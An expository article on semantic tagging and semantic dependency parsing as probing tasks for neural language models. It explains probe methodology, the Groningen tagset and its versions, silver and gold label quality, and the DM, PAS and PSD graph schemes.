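# Semantic Tagging and Semantic Dependency Parsing as Tests of Whether Representations Encode Sentence Meaning

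## What the two tasks ask of a representation

Semantic tagging and semantic dependency parsing are annotation tasks in computational linguistics. A semantic tag marks what a word contributes to the meaning of its sentence, such as naming a person, describing a present event, or negating something. A semantic dependency is a labelled link between two words, and together the links in a sentence show who did what to whom. Linguists designed both tasks as steps towards computing the meaning of whole sentences. Researchers now also use them to study neural networks, by testing how well a simple program can recover the labels from the numbers inside a network that was not trained on either task.

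### Vectors and layers

A neural language system works on vectors, which are lists of typically several hundred or several thousand numbers. The system first looks up a stored vector for each word in a sentence, the same one wherever the word occurs. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every word, mixing in information from the words around it. The vector for a word at a given layer is the word's representation at that layer, and the stored vector counts as layer 0. An eight-word sentence in a network with four layers therefore yields forty vectors, five for each word.

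Most current systems use the transformer, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call the standard architecture for large language models. A transformer layer adds to the vector it receives and does not replace it. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), the vector $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{MHA}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{FFN}}$$

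The first increment comes from attention, the part of the layer that brings in information from other positions, and the second comes from a small network that works on each position separately. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) describes the result as "a sequence of sequences of vectors". The early experiments with semantic tags used an older design, the recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word and carries a running state. The difference matters little for testing, since both designs supply a vector for every word at every layer.

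### The probe

The usual experiment has three steps. Belinkov, Màrquez and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Layers of Representation in Neural Machine Translation*, followed them when they brought semantic tagging to the study of translation systems:

1. Train a model, or take one that already exists. Belinkov's group trained networks to translate from English into Arabic, Spanish, French, Russian and Chinese, using two million sentences from United Nations documents. The training data held sentences and their translations, with no linguistic labels.
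2. Freeze the model and extract its vectors. To freeze a model is to stop changing its parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The experimenter runs a new set of sentences through it, this time sentences whose words carry labels, and stores the vector for each word at a chosen layer.
3. Train a small classifier to predict the labels from the stored vectors, and measure its accuracy on sentences kept out of its training. This classifier is the probe.

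The probe $g$ maps $f_l(x)$, the representation of input $x$ at layer $l$ of the model $f$, to a label $z$. Training updates $g$ but not $f$. *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories* (2023) explains that freezing the model ensures that all learning happens in the probe. If training also updated the model, the model would gradually turn into a tagger, and the final score would no longer describe its original representations.

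*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, traces probing to two groups who trained classifiers on fixed word vectors in 2015. Later groups applied it to sentence vectors and to the inner states of recurrent networks. They shared the complaint that a network could translate well without anyone being able to tell what its vectors contained. Probing has remained in use as newer models have replaced those networks. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), linear probes on a frozen language model's vectors predict whether the model will succeed at a task before it generates any of its answer.

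### One sentence, labelled twice

Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2019), in *On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models*, illustrate both tasks on the sentence "Obama receives Netanyahu in the capital of USA". The semantic tags follow a scheme that Bjerva, Plank and Bos (2016) introduced in *Semantic Tagging with Deep Residual Networks*. The example shows them next to part-of-speech tags, which mark grammatical classes such as noun and verb.

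| Word | Part of speech | Semantic tag |
|---|---|---|
| Obama | proper noun | PER (person) |
| receives | verb, third person singular present | ENS (event, present simple) |
| Netanyahu | proper noun | PER (person) |
| in | preposition | REL (relation) |
| the | determiner | DEF (definite) |
| capital | noun | REL (relation) |
| of | preposition | REL (relation) |
| USA | proper noun | GEO (geographical entity) |

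The tag for "capital" is probably a slip. Bjerva and colleagues put ordinary nouns such as "house" under "concept", and it is hard to see why "capital" should share a class with "in" and "of". The rest of the table shows the scheme's purpose. "Obama" and "USA" are both proper nouns, but their semantic tags distinguish a person from a place.

Semantic dependencies describe the same sentence by the links between its words. In the scheme that Belinkov's group used, one of three in common use, a link labelled ACT-arg runs from "receives" to "Obama", who does the receiving. Another, PAT-arg, runs from "receives" to "Netanyahu", whom the action affects. LOC marks "capital" as the location, and APP connects "capital" to "USA", which it belongs to. The graph leaves out "in", "the" and "of" because the scheme treats them as adding no participant or event.

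In semantic dependency labelling, the probe is given two words already known to be linked, such as "receives" and "Obama", and only has to label the link. In semantic dependency parsing, a system starts with just the sentence and must also find the linked pairs. In the eight-word example, these are four of the fifty-six possible ordered pairs.

Belinkov and colleagues chose labelling, and gave the probe the two words' vectors concatenated, with the governing word first. They conceded that this was limited in scope, but pointed out that many working parsers also find the links first and then label them. Testing only labelling makes the test easier to pass, and a high score is no evidence that anyone could recover the links from the same vectors.

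### Where parts of speech and syntax trees fall short

Earlier probes tested for grammar, and there was plenty of annotated text to train them on. The argument for separate semantic labels is that grammatical labels miss some distinctions in meaning. Bjerva and colleagues argued that part-of-speech tags often contain "both irrelevant and insufficient information" for working out meaning. Their first example is "every", "no" and "some". A standard English tagset labels all three as determiners, but swapping one for another changes what a sentence claims. Because there are few such words, some earlier systems listed them by hand. Bjerva and colleagues objected that such a list works for only one language, and that a word like "any" has several readings that only context can settle.

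Belinkov and colleagues offered a pair of sentences that makes the point about context more sharply:

- Sarah bought herself a book.
- Sarah herself bought a book.

"Herself" is a personal pronoun in both "Sarah bought herself a book" and "Sarah herself bought a book", so its part-of-speech tag is the same, but its semantic tag differs. In the first sentence it is reflexive (REF), because Sarah is the one who gets the book. In the second it adds emphasis (EMP), stressing that Sarah bought the book and no one did it for her. The distinction matters for translation. Belinkov's (2018) doctoral thesis on these experiments, *On Internal Language Representations in Deep Learning*, shows this with the Spanish versions, "Sarah se compró un libro" and "Sarah misma compró un libro".

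The pair also shows why layers matter. At layer 0 the two occurrences of "herself" have the same vector, so no probe, however powerful, could distinguish them. Any difference has to come from context, which enters from layer 1 upwards. Belinkov and colleagues concluded that a translation system "needs to learn different representations" of the word in the two sentences. That is plausible but does not quite follow. A system could choose between "se" and "misma" by combining the vectors of several words when translating, and leave the vector of "herself" much the same. A probe given only that vector would then miss a distinction that the system makes correctly.

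Syntax trees go beyond single words and already contain relations such as subject and object. But in a tree, exactly one directed path leads from the root to each word, as the organisers of a SemEval parsing competition explain on the task page, *SDP 2015*, and relations of meaning often break this rule. In the thesis, Belinkov uses the sentence "John wanted to buy apples and oranges". The syntax tree makes John the subject of "wanted" and doesn't link John to "buy". But John is also the intended buyer, so a semantic graph links both verbs to "John". The graph also leaves "to" and "and" unattached, whereas a tree must attach every word. In *SemEval 2015 Task 18*, the report on the competition, Oepen, Kuhlmann and colleagues (2015) gave these two reasons for calling parsers built for trees "ill-suited" to producing representations of meaning.

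### Why researchers chose these tasks

Meaning has many aspects, and one could probe for any of them. Belinkov and colleagues gave three reasons for starting with semantic tags, and each is sound, with some reservations.

Semantic tagging gives each word one label, which is far easier than building a complete structure of relations, and it suits a method that takes one vector at a time. But a probe can predict some of the labels from a representation that encodes very little. For example, "the" is definite nearly everywhere, so a probe can label it correctly from the word's identity alone.

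Labelled text is also plentiful. The training set of Bjerva and colleagues has more than 42,000 sentences, with about 930,000 words and punctuation marks. It is much larger than most collections for comparable tasks, such as deciding which sense of an ambiguous word a writer intended. However, software produced most of the labels, so some are wrong.

Finally, the tagset is meant to be neutral between languages, which makes it attractive for studying translation. Bjerva and colleagues developed it from parallel texts in English, German, Dutch and Italian. All four are European languages, and German and Dutch are closely related to English. The first probing experiments had labelled data only for English, so no probe had yet tested the tagset's neutrality. Even in the 2019 study, the German training set had 1,490 sentences, against 14,084 for English.

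Other researchers soon adopted the task. *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations* (2019) includes semantic tagging among its seventeen English probing tasks, along with part-of-speech tagging and several tests of syntax.

Semantic tags do not capture who does what to whom. "Netanyahu receives Obama in the capital of USA" has the same sequence of tags as the original, although host and guest have swapped. A probe could therefore score perfectly on both sentences even if the vectors held no information about these roles. Belinkov gives this kind of limitation as the motive for moving from properties of words to relations between them, and the later experiments added syntactic and semantic dependency labels. Dependencies are also practical to test because each one joins exactly two words, so the experimenter can build the probe's input from existing vectors. Belinkov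 and colleagues described predicate-argument relations as only "a first step towards semantic structure".

### What a score can mean

All the work on semantic tagging and semantic dependency parsing raises the question of what one may conclude when a probe succeeds and when it fails. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026), a review of 337 articles on syntax in language models, sets out the standard argument that if a classifier can recover a property from a layer, the layer encodes that property. A probe that labels nine words in ten correctly would naturally be taken as evidence of such encoding. Belinkov found that researchers had drawn various conclusions from good scores, about the quality of the representations, how readable the information is, and even how the model does its work. They had taken poor scores to mean that the property was absent or in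 no usable form.

Some information theory helps to see why the two cases differ. Let $h$ be a word's vector and $z$ its label. The information that the vector carries about the label is

$$I(h;z) = H(z) - H(z \mid h)$$

where $H(z)$ is the uncertainty about the label beforehand and $H(z \mid h)$ the uncertainty that remains once the vector is known. Belinkov describes training a probe as an attempt to maximise this quantity. An actual probe can fall short of the maximum, because it may be too simple or have too few examples to learn from. Its performance on new sentences therefore gives something like a minimum for the information present. A good score shows that at least that much is there, while a bad one leaves open that a better probe would have found more.

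A probe can also fail for more mundane reasons. The distinction may be encoded in the vectors of neighbouring words, as it might be with "herself". The labels may also be wrong. If a test set tagged "capital" as REL, a probe that correctly predicted "concept" would be marked wrong.

Success is harder to interpret than the formula suggests, because the words of a sentence alone already carry most of what a human annotator needs to tag it. A similar problem arises outside linguistics. In *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), a study of AI agents that must decide whether to ask the user a question or act, probes on the agents' internal vectors predicted the decision almost perfectly, scoring close to 1.0 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. But a classifier given only the content of the prompt, with no access to the model's internals, scored 0.93 to 0.99 on one family of models. The study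 therefore does not treat decodability itself as the finding.

A probe may also extract information that the model doesn't use. The probe and the model are trained separately, for different purposes, and none of the three steps connects the probe's success to the model's output. Graichen and colleagues repeat this warning and think it has had an effect. In their collection, the number of probing studies on models that use context from both sides of a word fell from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023, after Belinkov's review appeared.

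Belinkov concluded that absolute claims about the quality of a representation are hard to defend but relative ones can be sound, and did not recommend abandoning the method. With proper controls, an experimenter can show that a property is easier to extract from one layer or model than from another. Finding out whether the model uses the property requires intervening in its representations and observing the effect on its output.

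## Semantic tags, their two levels and where the labels come from

The semantic tags in these experiments come from the University of Groningen, where Johan Bos and colleagues built two collections of text with annotated meanings. The older one, the Groningen Meaning Bank, is in English only and had 10,000 documents and about 1.35 million words and punctuation marks in its 2014 release. The later Parallel Meaning Bank pairs English texts with translations, at first into German, Dutch and Italian. Bjerva and colleagues published the tagset in 2016, and *Towards Universal Semantic Tagging* (Abzianidze and Bos, 2017) revised it. The codes below follow the revision, version 0.7, unless an earlier version is named. *Creating a Hybrid Rule and Neural Network Based Semantic Tagger* (Moore, Rayson and colleagues, 2026) also uses the term "semantic tagging", but for PyMUSAS, a separate framework.

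### The thirteen classes

Every unit of a sentence gets one fine tag, and every fine tag belongs to one of 13 coarse classes.

| Coarse class | Some of its fine tags, with example words |
|---|---|
| ANA, anaphoric | PRO pronoun (she), DEF definite (the), REF reflexive (herself), EMP emphasising (himself) |
| ACT, speech act | GRE greeting (hi), HES hesitation (err), QUE interrogative (who) |
| ATT, attribute | QUC concrete quantity (two), COL colour (red), IST intersective (open), SST subsective (skilful), PRI privative (former), REL relation (in) |
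| COM, comparative | MOR more (better), TOP most (most), ORD ordinal (third) |
| UNE, unnamed entity | CON concept (dog), ROL role (student), GRP group (group) |
| DXS, deixis | DXP place (here, this), DXT time (later), DXD discourse (latter) |
| LOG, logical | AND (every, and), DIS (some, or), IMP implication (if), NIL empty (full stop) |
| MOD, modality | NOT negation (without), NEC necessity (must), POS possibility (might) |
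| DSC, discourse | SUB subordinate (because), COO coordinate (so), APP apposition (which), BUT contrast (yet) |
| NAM, named entity | PER person (Sherlock Holmes), GPE geo-political entity (Japan), GEO geographical location (Alps), UOM unit of measurement (meter) |
| EVE, events | EXS untensed simple (to walk), ENS present simple (walks), EPS past simple (ate), EXT untensed perfect (eaten) |
| TNS, tense and aspect | NOW present (is skiing), PST past (was baked), FUT future (will) |
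| TIM, temporal entity | DOW day of week (Thursday), MOY month (April), CLO clock time (noon) |

Many of the distinctions exist because they support different inferences. An open shop is a shop and is open, so "open" is intersective. A skilful surgeon is a surgeon but may be a clumsy driver, so "skilful" holds only relative to its noun. A former president is not a president. A part-of-speech tagger would label all three words as adjectives. Semantic tags also separate nouns into roles and concepts for a similar reason. As Abzianidze, Bjerva and colleagues (2017) point out in *The Parallel Meaning Bank*, one person can be both a boxer and a semanticist (roles), but nothing is both a wheel and a table (concepts).

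The tag AND covers both conjunction and universal quantification, and DIS covers both disjunction and existential quantification. These groupings make sense logically. "Every guest slept" amounts to saying that the first guest slept, and the second slept, and so on through the list, while "Some guest slept" amounts to the same list joined with "or".

Verb tags come from two classes, one for events and one for tense. "Ate" expresses both an event and past tense, and gets the single tag EPS. In "has eaten", the auxiliary "has" gets NOW and "eaten" gets EXT, so a probe does not need to detect tense in the vector for "eaten".

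Abzianidze and Bos call the division into classes informal because many tags would fit in several classes. Two tags changed class between the 2016 version and theirs. BUT moved from logic to discourse, and UOM moved from attributes to named entities. Scores for the coarse classes, which experimenters often report alongside scores for the fine-grained tags, therefore depend partly on which class the designers chose for each tag.

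A semantic tag can apply to several words or to part of one. "United States" counts as one unit, while Abzianidze, Bjerva and colleagues split "impossible" in two so that "im" can have the tag NOT. Anyone extracting vectors from a model has to decide which vector represents such a unit. For their tagger, Bjerva and colleagues added the vectors of the words in a name like "International Organization for Migration".

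### Words that change tag with context

Most pronouns, articles and conjunctions are easy to tag from a list. A few have several meanings, and these are the best test of whether a word's vector encodes information from its context.

Abzianidze and Bos tag the sentence "Any contribution was appreciated but we haven't got any." The first "any" gets AND because every contribution was appreciated, and the second gets DIS because the speaker denies that there was even one. The article "a" can also take either tag. It is normally DIS, but they tag it AND in "He himself can earn $100 a day" because "a day" means "each day".

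The comma has at least six possible tags in version 0.7. In "my brother, a boxer, left", it introduces a second description of the same person (APP). In "tea, coffee or milk" it means "or" (DIS), and in "cats, dogs and horses sleep" it means "and" (AND). It can also join two clauses (COO) or help form a group that acts together, as in "John, Mary and Sam gathered" (GRP). Often it adds nothing to the meaning and is tagged NIL.

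Much like the comma, "and" takes different tags depending on its use. In "Ann and Bill slept", the tag is AND because each of them slept. In "Ann slept and Bill read", the tag is COO because the word connects two statements. In "Ann and Bill gathered", it is GRP because gathering takes more than one person. The line between AND and COO is not sharp, since two joined clauses are also a logical conjunction. Abzianidze and Bos reserve AND for joined phrases and for relations whose logic is fairly transparent, which leaves the annotator some discretion.

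Here is one of their sentences in full:

| Unit | Tag | Meaning of the tag |
|---|---|---|
| My | HAS | possessive |
| sister | ROL | role |
| went | EPS | event, past simple |
| to | REL | relation |
| the | DEF | definite |
| United States | GPE | geo-political entity |
| to | SUB | subordinate relation |
| study | EXS | event, untensed simple |
| English | CON | concept |
| . | NIL | empty |

The two occurrences of "to" get different tags. The first relates the trip to its destination, and the second introduces what the sister went there to do. Elsewhere, Abzianidze and Bos give the "to" of an infinitive as an example of NIL, so the word has three possible tags. "United States" is GPE, a place with a political or social identity. They reserve GEO for features such as the Alps and the Nile, so by their definitions the "USA" in the sentence about Obama and Netanyahu should also have been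 GPE.

### What the tags were for

Semantic tags were designed to help a program called Boxer turn sentences into logical formulas. Boxer uses each word's grammatical category and semantic tag to choose a formula for the word, then combines these formulas into one for the sentence.

The categories come from combinatory categorial grammar, in which a category spells out what a word combines with. "Walk" has the category $S\backslash NP$, meaning that it takes a noun phrase on its left and yields a sentence. "Study", in the sentence above, has the category $(S\backslash NP)/NP$, because it also needs a noun phrase on its right. For a word with the tag EXS, the core of the formula is then

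$$S\backslash NP \;\mapsto\; \exists e\,[\text{SYM}(e) \wedge R_1(e,x)]$$

$$(S\backslash NP)/NP \;\mapsto\; \exists e\,[\text{SYM}(e) \wedge R_1(e,x) \wedge R_2(e,y)]$$

The full versions also have slots that connect the verb to quantifiers and modifiers. The second line means that there is an event $e$ of the kind SYM, in which $x$ has the role $R_1$ and $y$ has the role $R_2$. The tag EXS supplies only this template. Boxer then replaces SYM with a symbol for the particular word, here "study", and fills in the roles.

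Semantic tags let Boxer interpret quantifiers, for example, without the word lists of earlier systems. "Every" calls for $\forall x(p(x) \rightarrow q(x))$ and "no" for $\neg\exists x(p(x) \wedge q(x))$, and Boxer can use the tags AND and NOT to choose between these formulas in any language. The Parallel Meaning Bank relied on this to annotate translations, using software to align each foreign word with its English counterpart and copy the annotation across.

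The tags omit some information because other layers of annotation cover it. *The Parallel Meaning Bank* (Abzianidze, van Noord and colleagues, 2020), a later account of the project, lists seven layers, including semantic tagging. Word senses and thematic roles, such as who acts and who undergoes the action, have their own layers, so "bank" is tagged CON whether it means a financial institution or the side of a river. The tags also do not mark syntactic function. "Green" is tagged COL both as an adjective and as a noun, and adjectives and adverbs share their tags. Abzianidze and Bos suggested that later versions might add gender, animacy or plurality.

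### Tags as extra supervision

The tags soon found a second use, as additional training labels for networks whose main task was something else. In this arrangement one network learns two tasks, and training minimises a weighted sum of their errors:

$$L = L_{\text{main}} + \lambda L_{\text{tags}}$$

Bjerva and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1 and made part-of-speech tagging the main task. On one version of a standard English dataset, accuracy rose from 94.92% to 95.71%. The strongest existing tagger they ran scored 95.17%.

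*What can we learn from Semantic Tagging?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2018) extended the experiment to syntactic parsing and to natural language inference, which means judging whether one sentence follows from another. Inference accuracy depended on how much of the network the two tasks shared. On SICK-E, a small inference dataset, it fell from 81.30% to 56.69% when the tasks shared every hidden layer, but rose to 84.57% when the network could learn what to share. Part-of-speech tagging and parsing improved under every arrangement.

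Abdou and colleagues tested whether these gains came from the tags or just from the extra parameters. On SNLI, a larger inference dataset, they kept the enlarged networks but gave the tagging task no weight in training. The gains disappeared, and so did the drop in performance from full sharing, so the tags were responsible for both.

These results show that the labels carry useful information, but not that a network trained without them encodes that information, which is what a probe tests. The gain in part-of-speech tagging also suggests that semantic tags and parts of speech overlap heavily, which complicates probing.

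### Which version?

Published counts of the fine tags disagree, even between papers that share authors. Bjerva and colleagues listed 75, of which 66 occur in their data. In early 2017 Abzianidze and colleagues gave the number as 80, citing the 2016 paper. Later that year Abzianidze and Bos removed 15 tags and added 13, giving 73 for version 0.7. That total implies a starting count of 75, but their table has asterisks on 15 new tags, not 13. In 2018 Abdou and colleagues still gave the number as 80, while *Multitask and Multilingual Modelling for Lexical Analysis* (2018) gives 72.

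The Parallel Meaning Bank's newest tag data is release 0.2.0, from January 2024. Its download page has no list of tags and refers users to Abzianidze and Bos, so version 0.7 is the nearest published description. An experimenter should count the labels in the file itself and report that number, which also determines how many outputs the probe has.

Some revisions change what a probe can test. The 2016 version separated "this" (PRX, near) from "that" (DST, distant), and Belinkov and colleagues used the pair to illustrate the value of semantic tags. Version 0.7 tags both demonstratives as DXP, so the tags no longer mark the contrast. The number of event tags fell from more than a dozen to five, because auxiliaries now mark more of the tense and aspect.

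Some of the codes are ambiguous. In the 2016 version, DIS is both the coarse class for discourse and the fine tag for "or" and "some" in the logic class, so a bar labelled DIS in a chart of results could stand for either. ENT is both the coarse class for entities such as "dog" and the fine tag for the present perfect, as on "has" in "has not yet perished". Version 0.7 renamed the discourse class DSC and the entity class UNE. POS is the tag for possibility in every version, but it is also the usual abbreviation for "part of speech" in the same papers.

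### Silver labels and gold labels

Bjerva and colleagues produced most of the training labels by running a simple program on the Groningen Meaning Bank. The program used handwritten rules to convert existing part-of-speech and named-entity labels into semantic tags. Software had also produced those input labels, and people had corrected some of them. The team then corrected the semantic tags for certain phenomena by hand. The resulting silver data consist of the large training set, 6,084 sentences for development and 12,168 for testing.

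For a more trustworthy test, they took sentences from the Parallel Meaning Bank and had one of the authors check every tag. Their text gives the number of sentences as 400, but their data table lists 356, with 1,718 units in all. The sentences average fewer than five units, compared with nearly 22 in the silver data. The same rule-based program assigned the initial tags, and a person correcting them may let a plausible but wrong one stand.

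| System | Silver accuracy | Gold accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent tag for each word | 84.64% | 77.39% |
| Best tagger on silver | 95.15% | 82.18% |
| Best tagger on gold | 95.14% | 83.64% |
| Tagger also trained on coarse classes | 94.58% | 73.73% |

The two scores usually quoted, 95.15% on silver and 83.64% on gold, come from slightly different networks, as the table shows. The choice of network makes little difference, only about 25 units on gold. The fall of more than 11 points from silver to gold is much larger. Part of this fall must reflect the change of material, since the baseline, which ignores context, also drops by 7 points. But the tagger also improves less on the baseline, eliminating about two thirds of its errors on silver and little more than a quarter on gold.

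The last row is the most worrying. That network had the coarse classes as an additional training task, and it scores within a point of the best on silver but below the baseline on gold. Evidently a network can score well on silver data while having learnt very little that holds up on human-checked labels.

### Recovering the rules

Belinkov and colleagues trained and tested their semantic probes only on the silver part, so most of the labels the probes had to predict came from the rule-based program.

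A rule could plausibly convert the part-of-speech tag for a past-tense verb into the semantic tag EPS. If a vector encodes the part of speech, a probe can learn the same conversion and predict EPS correctly every time. The score would be reported as semantic, although the vector needed to encode only a grammatical fact, which earlier probes had already found in such networks. Named-entity tags also depend on grammar, since according to the Groningen bank's *Annotation Manual*, in general only words with the part-of-speech tag for proper nouns receive one.

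Where a tagging rule is wrong, a probe can lose marks for getting the meaning right. If the program had tagged every "any" as DIS, a probe that recognised the universal reading would be marked wrong, while one that ignored the context would score perfectly. Hand correction removed some but not all of these errors, and probing has revealed some of the rest.

Silver results are still informative. Parts of speech depend on context too, so a probe that beats the most-frequent-tag baseline has found some contextual information. But silver labels can't show whether that information goes beyond grammar and entity types. One way to check is to train a classifier on only the word, its part of speech and its entity type, and compare its score with the probe's. Another is to score the probe only on words such as "herself", whose part of speech doesn't determine the semantic tag.

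### Later data

The Parallel Meaning Bank grades its annotations more strictly. Gold means people checked everything, silver means they corrected at least one thing, and bronze means the output is purely automatic. *Evaluating Scoped Meaning Representations* (van Noord, Abzianidze and colleagues, 2018) explains that each layer of annotation has its own grade, so a sentence can have gold word senses and bronze tags.

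The "silver" label is still a weak guarantee, since one correction is enough to qualify. The silver tags that Abzianidze and Bos used in 2017, for 457,000 units, came from the neural tagger of Bjerva and colleagues, with some manual corrections. That tagger was trained on the rule-based labels, so the silver tags may still indirectly reflect the old rules. A simple statistical tagger trained on this data reached 86.89% on 2,400 gold sentences, compared with 82.18% for the most-frequent-tag baseline. Abzianidze and Bos warn against comparing this result with the earlier 83.64%, because both the data and the tagset had changed.

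Release 0.2.0 has 14,129 gold instances for English, 2,924 for German, 1,741 for Italian and 1,354 for Dutch, so gold labels are no longer scarce and there is little reason to test a probe on silver labels alone.

*Universal Semantic Tagging for English and Mandarin Chinese* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2021) describes a hand-tagged collection of longer sentences. It has 1,100 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, averaging 25 units, with Chinese translations, and another 1,000 Chinese sentences. The Chinese half is a serious test of the claim that the tagset is neutral between languages. Li and colleagues had to add six tags and drop several others, including those for present and past tense, for which Chinese verbs do not inflect. In 500 aligned sentence pairs, only 3,392 of 7,295 aligned word pairs (46.5%) had matching tags. Loose translation and the altered tagset account for part of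 the mismatch.

Two annotators agreed on 91.2% of the English tags. They did not always agree with the tagset's designers. The "a" in "$27 a share" is tagged DIS, but Abzianidze and Bos would presumably have used AND, as in "$100 a day".

Li and colleagues also used the collection to gauge how much semantic tags overlap with grammar, by training a recurrent tagger with and without the correct parts of speech as additional input. With ordinary word vectors, parts of speech raised English accuracy from 83.1% to 89.6%. When the tagger also received frozen vectors from BERT, a transformer language model, accuracy was 93.4% without parts of speech, and adding them gained only 1.2 points. BERT's vectors apparently already contained much of the information that makes parts of speech useful to a semantic tagger. They also contain other useful information, since the tagger with BERT's vectors and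 no parts of speech was nearly four points more accurate than the one with parts of speech and only ordinary vectors.

Human annotators also rely on grammar. In a pilot with another 50 sentences, agreement rose from 95.2% to 96.1% on English and from 90.8% to 93.6% on Chinese when the annotators could see part-of-speech tags. Li and colleagues doubted that higher agreement meant better labels. For instance, "unable" could be tagged NOT or POS, since it expresses both negation and possibility, but once the annotators saw that it was an adjective, they tended to choose IST, the usual tag for adjectives.

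## Semantic dependency graphs and how they are scored

Semantic tags leave out who does what to whom. Semantic dependency graphs record it, as labelled links between words. For a sentence of $n$ words and punctuation marks, Oepen, Kuhlmann and colleagues (2014), in *SemEval 2014 Task 8*, define such a graph as

$$G = (V, E, \ell_V, \ell_E)$$

Here $V = \{1, \dots, n\}$ has one node for each word or punctuation mark, and $E \subseteq V \times V$ is the set of edges. Each edge runs from a predicate to a word that fills one of its roles, and the function $\ell_E$ labels the edge with that role. The function $\ell_V$ gives each node its word form, dictionary form and part of speech, and marks whether it is a top node, which is roughly the main predicate of the sentence.

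One of the shortest sentences in the data is "Ms. Haag plays Elianti." In the DM scheme, its graph has three labelled edges: ARG1 from "plays" to "Haag", ARG2 from "plays" to "Elianti", and "compound" from "Ms." to "Haag". "Haag" therefore has two heads and the full stop has none, neither of which a dependency tree allows. Ezquerro, Vilares and Gómez-Rodríguez (2024) note in *Dependency Graph Parsing as Sequence Labeling* that a tree also rules out cycles, which are paths that lead back to where they began. The definition of a semantic graph permits cycles, but the organisers of the SemEval competitions removed every sentence whose graph had one.

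Peng, Thomson and Smith (2017), in *Deep Multitask Learning for Semantic Dependency Parsing*, use the sentence "John wants to eat", which works like the earlier example about buying apples and oranges. Leaving aside the top node, the tree and the graph have three edges each:

| Edge | Syntactic tree | Semantic graph (DM) |
|---|---|---|
| wants → John | subject | ARG1 |
| wants → eat | complement | ARG2 |
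| eat → John | no edge | ARG1 |
| eat → to | marker | no edge |

The graph leaves out words such as "to", which often stand between the words it links. One of the organisers' examples begins "A similar technique is almost impossible to apply to other crops". Wu, Peng and Smith (2020) point out in *Infusing Finetuning with Semantic Dependencies* that DM links "apply" directly to "technique", "crops" and "impossible", while a syntactic analysis connects the same pairs only through other words.

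An older task, semantic role labelling, also recovers who did what to whom, but usually only for verbs and some nouns. A semantic dependency graph connects all the content words of a sentence in one structure, so it also covers adjectives, possessives, comparatives and conjunctions.

### DM, PAS and PSD

The three main schemes annotate the same English sentences, and each converts an existing resource into graphs.

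DM, short for DELPH-IN MRS-derived bi-lexical dependencies, comes from DeepBank, a manual re-annotation of newspaper text based on the English Resource Grammar. The grammar supplies candidate analyses, which people then correct, and each analysis includes a logical form. Software converts the logical form into a graph by removing the variables and then reducing what remains to links between words. Oepen and colleagues call this conversion "lossy".

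PAS (predicate-argument structures) comes from the Enju Treebank. According to the organisers, software produced that treebank from the syntax trees of the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of parsed English. Peng and colleagues instead describe it as the output of the Enju parser. Neither they nor the organisers mention anyone checking the result by hand.

PSD (Prague Semantic Dependencies), which the 2014 competition called PCEDT, comes from the Prague Czech-English Dependency Treebank, which has the same newspaper articles with Czech translations. Its graphs are based on the treebank's "tectogrammatical" layer, which describes the meaning of each sentence as a tree. The organisers do not say how thoroughly people checked this layer, so the reference graphs of the three schemes may differ in reliability, although the competitions treat them all as gold.

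The 2015 report by Oepen and colleagues gives these figures for the English newspaper data:

| | DM | PAS | PSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge labels | 59 | 42 | 91 |
| Unattached words and punctuation marks | 23.0% | 4.4% | 35.8% |
| Attached words with more than one head | 27.4% | 29.4% | 11.4% |
| Graphs that are trees | 2.3% | 1.2% | 42.2% |

The sentence about crops shows where the differences come from:

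| Part of the sentence | DM | PAS | PSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a" | edge to "technique" | edge to "technique" | unattached |
| "similar" | edge to "technique" | edge to "technique" | edge from "technique" |
| "to" before "apply" | unattached | edge to "apply" | unattached |
| "cotton, soybeans and rice" | a chain starting at "cotton", with "and" only in a label | "and" as head, with "and" and the comma each taking a left and a right member | edges from "and" to all three nouns |

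The schemes also differ on noun compounds. PSD treats "employee stock investment plans" as plans by employees for investment in stocks, and labels "stock" as the thing invested in. DM groups "employee stock" together, as a kind of stock, and labels every link "compound". PAS applies a fixed left-to-right grouping and doesn't interpret the relations. The organisers accept that deciding such cases may require context and expert knowledge, and that no single graph is objectively correct.

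Which scheme is closest to syntax depends on what one compares. PSD has by far the most trees, and like most syntactic schemes it draws edges from nouns to their adjectives. But Peng and colleagues say that PAS follows syntax most closely, and parser results support this. In 2015 a team from Turku found that giving its parser correct syntax trees instead of machine-made ones removed more than half of its errors on PAS, but only about 15% on DM and 11% on PSD. *Schema-Free Dependency Parsing via Sequence Generation* (2022) describes a parser that gained 2.3 points on PAS from also training on syntax trees, but no more than half a point on the others. Both results make sense if PAS takes its structures from the Penn Treebank's trees. A probe that succeeds on PAS may therefore have found little beyond syntax.

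The organisers also measured how much the schemes overlap in which words they link, from 0 to 1, ignoring labels and punctuation. DM and PAS overlap by 0.67, but DM and PSD by only 0.26. The second figure rises to 0.57 when edge direction is ignored, which means that much of the difference between DM and PSD is in which word is the predicate. The figures are identical in the 2014 and 2015 reports, although the organisers revised the DM and PSD graphs in between, so they probably describe the older data.

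### Roles, arguments and modifiers in PSD

DM and PAS mostly number the arguments of a predicate. In the sentence about crops, "technique" is ARG1 of "similar" in DM, but that doesn't make it an actor. PSD labels name the role itself, and these five are among the most important:

| Label | Role | Example, with the role-filler in italics |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | actor | *She* gave me the ball |
| PAT | patient | She gave me the *ball* |
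| ADDR | addressee | She gave *me* the ball |
| LOC | location | Obama receives Netanyahu in the *capital* |
| BEN | beneficiary | She baked a cake for *me* |

The role names are approximate. An addressee need not be a person, for instance; PSD makes "crops" the addressee of "apply". The roles are supposed to stay the same when the wording changes. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with "She gave me the ball" and "She gave the ball to me", where "me" has a different grammatical form but the same role.

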